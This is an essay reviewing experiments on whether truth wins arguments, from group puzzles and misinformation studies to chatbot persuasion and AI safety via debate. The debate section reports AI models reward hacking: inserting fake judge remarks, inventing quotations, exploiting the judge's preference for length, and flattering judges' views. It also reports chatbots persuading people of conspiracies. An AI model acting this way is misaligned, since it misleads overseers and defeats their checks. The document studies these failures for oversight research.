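Mathematical models of argument assume that truth has some advantage, such as a certificate that nobody can forge. Experiments can test whether truth has an advantage in practice. A researcher picks a question with a known answer, lets people argue or read about it, and counts how many believe the right answer before and after. But a rise in correct answers doesn't show that being right helped, since a persuasive speaker might have raised belief in a wrong answer just as much. The most useful experiments therefore also have somebody argue for the wrong answer.

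### When one person who is right convinces the rest

In the 1960s the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

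In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 American students. Three of the 32 who worked alone (9 per cent) chose the right cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75 per cent). Three people are too few to give a reliable estimate of how many students in the groups knew the answer at the start, so it is unclear whether any groups worked it out together. If 9 per cent knew it, only about 43 per cent of six-person groups would have contained anyone who did, and some groups must have worked it out together. If 20 per cent knew it, 74 per cent of groups would have contained at least one of them, and one person convincing the others would explain nearly the whole result.

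Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as long as one member has it. Laughlin's *Group Problem Solving* (2011) reviews decades of research on when this happens. His main explanation, which he and Alan Ellis set out in 1986, is *demonstrability*, or how far a person who is right can prove it to the others. Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for it. The group must agree on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. The members who are wrong must know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

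Demonstrability therefore depends on the people as well as the question. If Orr can read and accepts that deeds settle boundaries, Ward can use the deed to prove the point in a minute. Ward can demonstrate much less with the same deed if Orr can't read.

Laughlin found that on mathematical problems, one correct member was usually enough for a group to get the right answer. On vocabulary and general knowledge, groups usually needed two, since a lone member can say what a word means but can't prove it. The number needed makes a large difference when few people know the answer. Suppose each member of a five-person group has a 20 per cent chance of knowing it. The group will be right 67 per cent of the time if one correct member is enough, 26 per cent if it takes two, and 6 per cent if it takes a majority.

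Errors can be easier to demonstrate than truths. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) had groups of four work out a hidden rule from examples, and compared each group with four people working alone. The groups found correct rules about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, but matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the examples had already disproved. A lone member could probably persuade the others to reject a wrong rule more easily than to accept the correct one, because a single counterexample disproves a rule, while no number of examples proves it.

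### Whether arguments or confidence do the work

People who are right may persuade others only because they sound confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, also found that confidence swayed groups more than correctness did. Some members who alone had the right answer kept quiet because they weren't sure of it.

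To separate the two influences, Trouche and colleagues used printed arguments that didn't show how confident the writer was. They gave 42 students in Paris problems such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Each student then read an argument by an earlier participant. Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and read an argument for the right answer, but in none of the 35 cases where they were right and read an argument for the wrong one.

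A second puzzle gave a more precise test. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her, but most people say there is no way to know. The argument persuaded 39 per cent of the 166 people who had given this wrong answer, and those who had been more confident were as likely to change their minds as those who had been less confident.

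Trouche and colleagues then changed the question so that the argument no longer worked. They asked whether a married person was looking at someone who was *also* married, which nobody can know without knowing whether Linda is married. The argument for "yes" now converted only one of the 26 people who had correctly answered that it was impossible to tell. The argument had therefore persuaded people in the original version because it was valid, not because it sounded clever. This is unusually direct evidence that truth has an advantage, because the two arguments were nearly the same except in their validity.

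The advantage was larger in conversation. When Swiss students discussed the original puzzle about Linda in small groups, the share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. All 11 of the analysed groups in which somebody started with the right answer adopted it, including four in which the most confident member had the wrong answer. Afterwards 39 per cent of the students solved two new puzzles of the same kind, so at least some had understood the argument rather than just deferring to whoever made it.

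Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles on which arguments were likely to matter most. Even so, more than half of the people who had the wrong answer kept it after reading a single good argument. Unlike Ward and Pell, the students also had no reason to mislead one another. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) tested whether that mattered by replacing discussion of Wason's puzzle with auctions in which people competed for money. The bidders learned as much as cooperating groups did. But they could also tell from their winnings whether they had been right, and voters seldom get such prompt feedback.

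### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

Laughlin distinguished problems with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgement, where the view that most group members hold at the start usually wins. The best-known evidence comes from *The American Jury* (1966), in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries. When seven to eleven of the twelve jurors voted to convict on the first ballot, the jury convicted 86 per cent of the time. When one to five did, it acquitted 91 per cent of the time.

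These juries may still have reached the right verdicts. The jurors had heard both sides in court before they voted, and the evidence may have already led most of them to the correct verdict. But if the first ballot nearly always decides the result, the discussion in the jury room has little effect on it.

Discussion can move groups in opposite directions on political and moral questions. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two cities in Colorado, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative. Small groups from each city discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. At most one city can have moved because its position on civil unions was just, so the other must have moved for some other reason. But these groups heard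 little from the opposing side, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of properly open argument.

Laughlin's conditions explain why moral questions are so hard to settle this way. The group has to agree on a system for deciding the question, and people can withdraw that agreement even in a logic puzzle. In one group that Trouche and colleagues left out of their analysis, a member found the right answer about Linda, but the group rejected it, arguing that widowed people, or people in civil unions, might be neither married nor unmarried. Once the group disputed the categories, the proof could not settle the puzzle. Arguments about justice are often also about categories, as when Ward and Pell dispute whether thirty years of digging counts as a claim.

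If the initial majority usually wins such disputes, argument among people like Orr helps the just side only when most of them already favour it. A new moral idea, like early opposition to slavery, starts out with only a small minority supporting it. But the experiments last an hour or an afternoon, whereas abolitionists argued for decades, producing new evidence and reaching people who had not yet formed an opinion. The results are therefore a reason not to expect the just side to win a single hearing, but much weaker evidence about what happens over a century.

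### How far true and false news travel

Unlike members of a small group, who hear everyone in it, the public hears mostly what other people pass on. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, each consisting of a tweet and all the retweets that followed from it. Fact-checking organisations had judged the stories in these cascades true, false or mixed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and people were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so the difference came from human choices.

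Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false news spread more broadly and deeper, through longer chains of people. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that the differences in depth and breadth almost entirely disappeared when they compared only cascades of the same size. False cascades were larger, but a false cascade of 500 people looked much like a true one of 500. They concluded that true and false news probably spread in the same way, except that false news is more infectious.

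A slight difference in infectiousness can have a large effect on the size of a cascade. If each person who shares a story leads 0.8 others to share it on average, the average cascade will contain five people (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If each leads 0.9 others to share it, the average cascade will contain ten.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was the reason, since the false stories were less like what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. If so, true stories start at a disadvantage in the competition for attention, because people who invent stories can make them as surprising as they like, without waiting for something surprising to happen.

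People can share a story without believing it, and some share false stories to mock them. The sample also included only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so it left out most ordinary true news, such as football scores. The study is evidence against the view that true stories spread better, but it doesn't show that most of what people believe is false.

### What corrections change

Brandeis's remedy for falsehood was more speech, but around 2010 some experiments suggested that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In the most famous, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Psychologists called this the backfire effect. Glaeser and Sunstein (2014), in *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, argued that this reaction could be rational, because people may take a denial as a sign that the original claim was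 true.

For example, suppose Orr is 80 per cent sure of a rumour that the council moved the boundary stone, and the council then denies it. If he thinks a guilty council would deny it 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 50 per cent of the time, the denial should make him 88 per cent sure of the rumour. But if he trusts the council, and thinks those figures are 20 per cent and 90 per cent, he should be only 47 per cent sure. Glaeser and Sunstein recommend "surprising validators", people whom the audience trusts and would not expect to support the correction. If Pell himself said that the council never touched the stone, Orr would have no reason to suspect a cover-up.

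The backfire effect turned out to be very hard to find. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave corrections to more than 10,000 people on 52 issues, many chosen because they divided Americans along party lines. None of the corrections backfired. Most people apparently treat a correction as at least some evidence that a claim is false, even when they want the claim to be true.

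*Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes a related experiment from 2019. People who read an article refuting a statement by Donald Trump knew the facts better afterwards, including those who supported him, but the article hardly changed what his supporters thought of him.

People can also believe a correction and still think worse of the person the false claim was about. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes an experiment in which one group read a news article containing a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. A second group read the claim without the correction, and a third saw neither. The correction completely removed people's belief in the claim, but those who had read the claim and its correction still thought worse of the candidate than those who had seen neither. Thorson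 calls this effect a "belief echo". If Orr hears that Ward forged the deed and then learns that he didn't, Orr may believe the correction but still like Ward less, and that may decide how Orr votes.

Being honest can also hurt a source's reputation. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed people imitation Twitter feeds in which news organisations retracted false reports. The retractions made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the media. Diodotus had similarly complained that honest advisers in Athens gained nothing by their honesty.

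Outside the laboratory, corrections are often shorter and fewer people see them. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom that tested short replies of the kind one user writes to another. The replies slightly reduced belief in false posts in Brazil and India, often by too little to rule out chance, and reduced it even less in the United Kingdom. Reifler and co-authors tracked what Americans read around the elections of 2020 and 2022. Most Trump supporters saw little content of any kind about election fraud, and they were less likely than Biden supporters to see articles that challenged false claims of fraud, partly because of the outlets they preferred.

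It is also hard to tell how much of a correction's success is due to its being true, because the corrections in most of these experiments are accurate. An authoritative article "correcting" something true might change just as many minds. Only an experiment that included such articles could measure how much being true helps a correction persuade people.

### Three months with fewer falsehoods

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on nearly 16,000 users of the two platforms, conducted with Meta, which owns both. For three months around the 2020 American election, the researchers removed posts from half the participants' feeds if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught the source spreading falsehoods at least twice. This cut exposure to those sources in the feeds by about 70 per cent. The researchers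 had chosen ten outcomes in advance for each platform, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and political polarisation. They found no measurable effect on any of them, even among people who had seen the most from such sources.

One reason may be that most people already saw little from such sources, which supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1 per cent on Instagram. About 23 per cent of Facebook users received nearly 80 per cent of this content, and AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) says that most exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow. Magdalena Wojcieszak, a co-author, says in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that people who see such content already have firm views and may look for material that supports them.

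Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, gives several reasons for caution in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice, so misleading posts by other sources stayed in the feeds. From around early November, Meta was also using 63 emergency measures to limit falsehoods for everyone, so even the comparison group saw fewer of them than usual. Removing a few more untrustworthy posts for three months might have little effect even if years of exposure to them have a large one.

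A Washington Post editorial, which an Ohio newspaper reprinted as *U.S. democracy doesn't require the truth police*, drew the stronger conclusion from the study that the best response to false speech "will always be more speech". The experiment doesn't support this, because it removed false posts and added no true ones. If seeing three fewer falsehoods a day leaves people's beliefs unchanged, seeing three more corrections may do so too. The result suggests that these posts had little influence in the short run, which weakens the case for removing them but doesn't show that truth is persuasive.

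Garrett (2026) reached a similar result in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* by tracking what two large groups of Americans did online, one during the 2020 election and the other during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Both studies measure effects on individual users. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses an effect on what people write. Platforms rank posts partly by how much users react to them, so people who post learn what spreads and produce more of it. According to PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure*, a European study found that YouTube channels with low credibility drew about eight times as much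 engagement per follower as highly credible ones. If this difference rewards careless work, the information available to everyone, including the comparison group, gets worse. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't detect this, because the people writing the posts hardly notice the change.

### Comparing places with more and less speech

Testing the comparative claim requires places where the rules on speech differ but little else does. In *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, Ho and Schauer (2015) say that existing research gives at best mixed support to the view that an idea's truth does much to explain who accepts it. They suggest looking for natural experiments in which a law restricts speech on one side of a boundary but not the other.

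Ho and Schauer examined the effects of American laws that ban campaigning near polling places. Voters who live just inside and just outside a no-campaigning zone should be much alike, so a sudden difference at its edge is probably due to the ban. The researchers studied more than 1.3 million voters in Manhattan and in Hudson County, New Jersey, and found some evidence that the ban lowered turnout inside the Hudson County zones. They suggest that without campaigners nearby, some people weren't reminded that there was an election.

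Ho and Schauer also studied laws that keep protesters away from abortion clinics, using statewide data from 1973 to 2011. If protest persuaded women not to have abortions, one might expect restricting it to raise the abortion rate. In Massachusetts the rate fell, if anything, after the law took effect. Ho and Schauer think the law may have pushed opponents of abortion towards quieter and more persuasive ways of speaking.

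Neither result shows whether truth did better. Turnout can rise without voters learning more about the candidates, and no fact about the abortion rate settles whether abortion is wrong. But researchers could use the same method to test the comparative claim by measuring beliefs about a factual question on both sides of the line. In the earlier notation, they would estimate p(t) for voters just outside the zone and q(t) for voters just inside it.

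### Chatbots arguing for truth and for falsehood

Chatbots are useful for these experiments because they can argue patiently and knowledgeably with thousands of people. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk one group out of their theories in a short conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated subject. The first group's confidence in their theories fell by about 20 per cent on average and was no higher two months later.

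The truth of the chatbot's claims seemed to matter. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of them and found that 127 were true, one was misleading and none was false. The conversations also did not weaken belief in conspiracies that had really happened. In a follow-up, the chatbot's effect on belief largely disappeared when the researchers told it to persuade people without using facts or evidence. Jones and Bergen report that the researchers partly credited the chatbot's familiarity with obscure versions of each theory, for which a human opponent would seldom have an answer ready. Godwin had imagined a tireless expert who refutes a prejudice one proposition at a time, and these conversations are the closest anyone has come to testing this idea. The chatbot did better than pessimists would expect, but most of the believers did not give up their theories.

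But the chatbot argued only against the conspiracy theories, so the experiment could not show whether it could defend them equally well. Costello and several colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). More than 2,700 Americans each discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The researchers told the chatbot to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had nearly the same effect. Participants also rated the chatbot more favourably when it had argued for the conspiracy.

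The same model argued both sides, so a difference in the advocates' skill can't explain why truth did no better. In the formula from the discussion of Aristotle, a and b were equal, and k, the amount that truth contributes, was close to 1. When the researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. Truth therefore had little or no advantage until the chatbot had to be accurate. We would expect this from economists' models of disclosure, in which Pell's certificate helps Orr only if Pell can't forge it.

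A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected what it had said, reversed the beliefs the first had created. But people may have believed whatever they heard last, so an experiment would also have to let the false side speak last to show that truth was responsible.

Politics is a harder test because people disagree about values as well as facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Additional training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and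 evidence.

Most of those claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Telling a model to use deceptive information made it no more persuasive than telling it to use information, so falsehood did not seem to be persuasive in itself. A likely explanation is that people respond to the number of relevant-sounding facts, and a model producing as many as it can will include more false ones. A reader can check the argument about the bat and the ball by adding two prices, but can't check twenty claims about housing policy during the conversation, so a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

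In all these experiments the chatbot was the only advocate, so there was no opponent to point out the false claims. Jones and Bergen suggest that if both sides of a dispute use chatbots, their effects might cancel out. Only experiments with two opposed speakers can show whether exposing an opponent's falsehoods would instead give the true side an advantage.

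## Debate between AI systems as a test of the claim

Companies train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers that score well. This stops working when the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Both systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. After training, people can use a system's opening answer without holding a debate, because a system that has faced many able opponents should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

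Irving and colleagues' proposal for debate between AI systems rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, truth has an advantage in debate, but they thought only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

### One short debate

In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise the judge where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska is ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali is ahead again. They go on until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

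The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers because the debate follows a single line of argument, whereas a full comparison would cover every point and every reply to it. If both debaters choose their strongest reply at each turn, the result is evidence of how the full comparison would come out. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game between two professional Go players and tell from the result which is probably better, without understanding the moves.

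Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the debate, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. This would be a bad rule for two people trying to learn from each other, but it makes more sense in training, where a debater that loses with Alaska can open with Hawaii next time.

### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 170. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check them all. Alice must therefore say how many primes are in each half of the range. If she says 95 below 500 and 75 from 500 upwards, Bob, who has counted them, says that the 75 is wrong. Alice must then divide the 75 between the two halves of that range, and Bob again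 points to a false figure. After about ten steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty steps.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of the parts she divides it into must be false too, so Bob always has something to attack. If she had given the correct total, 168, he would have had nothing to attack.

A general version of this result comes from the theory of computation. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a single adviser's answer if it has a short proof. With two debaters who have unlimited computing power and never make mistakes, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since real debaters have limits. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a true answer can also lose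 if the debate is one round too short.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob beats Alice on the primes because he knows which of her figures is false. Suppose instead that they are arguing about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both can quickly test the number and see that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and Bob can't tell which. If he challenges one at random, it will probably be true. Even if he picks the false one, Alice can divide that range into 100 smaller ones.

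Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Here it is easier to lie than to refute the lie, even though both debaters know that Alice is lying. Bob might still win by teaching the judge the quick test, but he can't do this if his knowledge comes from long experience that he can't break into steps. Obfuscated arguments appeared in experiments before anyone had a defence against them. Godwin's patient speaker would have the same trouble, since he has to find a false proposition before he can refute it.

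*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and they argue about that part next. In the example, Bob gives each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true, though he is certain that one of them is false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Because her reward depends on the size of his error, she gains almost nothing by lying.

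Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on average, Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, up to 14 of those 60 could be wrong and most studies would still favour the drug. An argument with many steps, all of which have to be right, is much less stable. To protect the judge from falsehoods, the method may reject such an argument even when it is sound. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the original proof's definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

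### What the proposal keeps and what it changes

In AI debate, as in an Athenian trial, speakers argue opposing sides. The judge, like John Stuart Mill's bystander, should have no stake in the result. Because the same model can argue both sides, AI debate comes closer than any public argument to the equal skill that James Mill required. When the debaters are equally skilled, the odds that the true side wins depend only on k, truth's contribution.

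The debaters also choose what to argue and may both give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Speaking time is limited, and a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points. Unlike the open discussion Habermas described, a debate has only two speakers, who must keep to a single line of argument.

The largest change from human debate is that AI debaters are trained to win. An Athenian litigant might go to court once, but AI debaters argue many thousands of times, and training makes whatever wins more common. Suppose a system starts with even odds of answering truthfully, and each round of training multiplies those odds by k. If k is 1.2, the system will answer truthfully about 97 per cent of the time after twenty rounds. If k is 0.9, it will do so about 11 per cent of the time. Even a small advantage or disadvantage for truth in each round could therefore determine whether the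 trained system is usually truthful.

Training magnifies the judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that debaters would learn to exploit this. They suggested using several judges or giving more weight to better ones. They acknowledged that training a very capable system to be convincing "sounds dangerous", and relied on the opponent to expose any manipulation.

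### Early experiments

In the first experiment, the debaters revealed pixels instead of arguing in words. The judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When Irving and colleagues had an honest debater and a liar take turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time, so making the liar commit to one answer helped the honest debater considerably.

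In 2022 experiments on reading comprehension, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had no time to read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held longer debates in which people could quote from the text and the judge could join in. Judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

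In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same advantage when AI models debated, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested questions without a hidden text, and on those questions judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone. Debate may have helped mainly by supplying missing information, which is easier than changing a firmly held opinion.

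### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. The study recruited 507 people as judges and had one of Anthropic's models argue both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Among people who read a debate, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among those who heard a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

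The debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from people guessing again with better luck. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, rose from 52 to 63 per cent, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the discussion itself did not improve accuracy. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight given to confident judges, produced the right answer 65.3 per cent of the time.

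Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. When the panel mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

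Weak judges sometimes do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers tried to settle their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a 2025 study in which debate did better than the other oversight methods tested, but every method failed more often as the supervised system grew stronger.

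### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments used debaters that had never trained against a judge, although debate was proposed as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They withheld the correct answers during training but used them to measure how often the judge was right.

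When the model only presented its solutions, it soon learned to make the judge accept wrong ones. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic.

The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent with an answer key in place of the judge. The gain from debate is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That stability matters more in practice, because on questions without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

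In early runs, the critic's statements grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Truth did better here when the rules restricted argument, although Jefferson thought it needed only free argument. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

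Rewards affected the models' behavior more than prompts did. Even when the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them, since it earned nothing by agreeing. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned in training to solve the problems instead. With a judge that couldn't reason at length, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the better judge, which supports the old view that each side should be able to answer the other.

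In another test, the researchers used an answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it just for recognising correct solutions, it learned to do so accurately. Recognising the truth was therefore much easier for it than convincing the judge.

### Slanted rhetoric and human judges

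*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) tested how well people resist rhetoric that favours neither truth nor falsehood. It used AI-written debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides worked from the same facts and could not invent any. In most debates one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, used one of four kinds of slanted rhetoric. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

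Slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four kinds of rhetoric had a statistically significant effect alone. The average effect is still a problem for the proposal, because training would reward a debater for using slanted rhetoric whether or not its answer was true.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers selected the debates. They kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the slanted side and none away from it, and replaced the rest. Unscreened rhetoric might have had less effect on people. But training debaters also reinforces whatever sways the judge, so the screened debates may be the better guide to what trained debaters would do.

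A more serious limit is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the other side slanted its own, so no opponent could point out the slant, as the proposal relies on opponents to do. There is some reason to think that pointing it out would help. The 88 people who correctly named the slanting side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they named the side after giving their verdict, and may have been readier to see bias in a side they had already rejected.

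Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the experiment used only four stories and kept the same order for each. The two stories in which the true side spoke second may have been harder. Overall, the judges did little better than chance. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges towards such evidence would help.

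### When there is no answer key

In all these experiments, somebody knew which side was right. Irving and colleagues had tried an informal game in which people debated whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and found lying extremely difficult. They admitted that someone could accept this and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with the wrong moral feelings. Kenton and colleagues expect that it may be much harder for an AI judge to tell sound reasoning from flattery when there is no objective answer to check against.

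Some of the researchers who studied mistaken judges had earlier tested debate on moral and other disputed questions. Because such questions have no agreed correct answer, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, judged a debater's honesty by whether it defended its own belief. They asked four AI models 300 questions, several times and in different words, and dropped every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording. The models then debated the remaining 145 questions in front of a weaker AI judge.

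All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared the arguments without being told the debaters' beliefs, it rated arguments that contradicted the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's opinions may explain both results. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating. If AI models learn similar moral views from similar training, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's as well, and could win with a worse argument. Testing this would require questions on which the debaters and the judge disagree.

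The models also tended to change sides when given a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. A debater that can choose its answer, as the original proposal allows, may therefore learn to tell judges what they already think. Sincerity would not solve the problem, because a sincere defender of slavery would count as honest by this measure.

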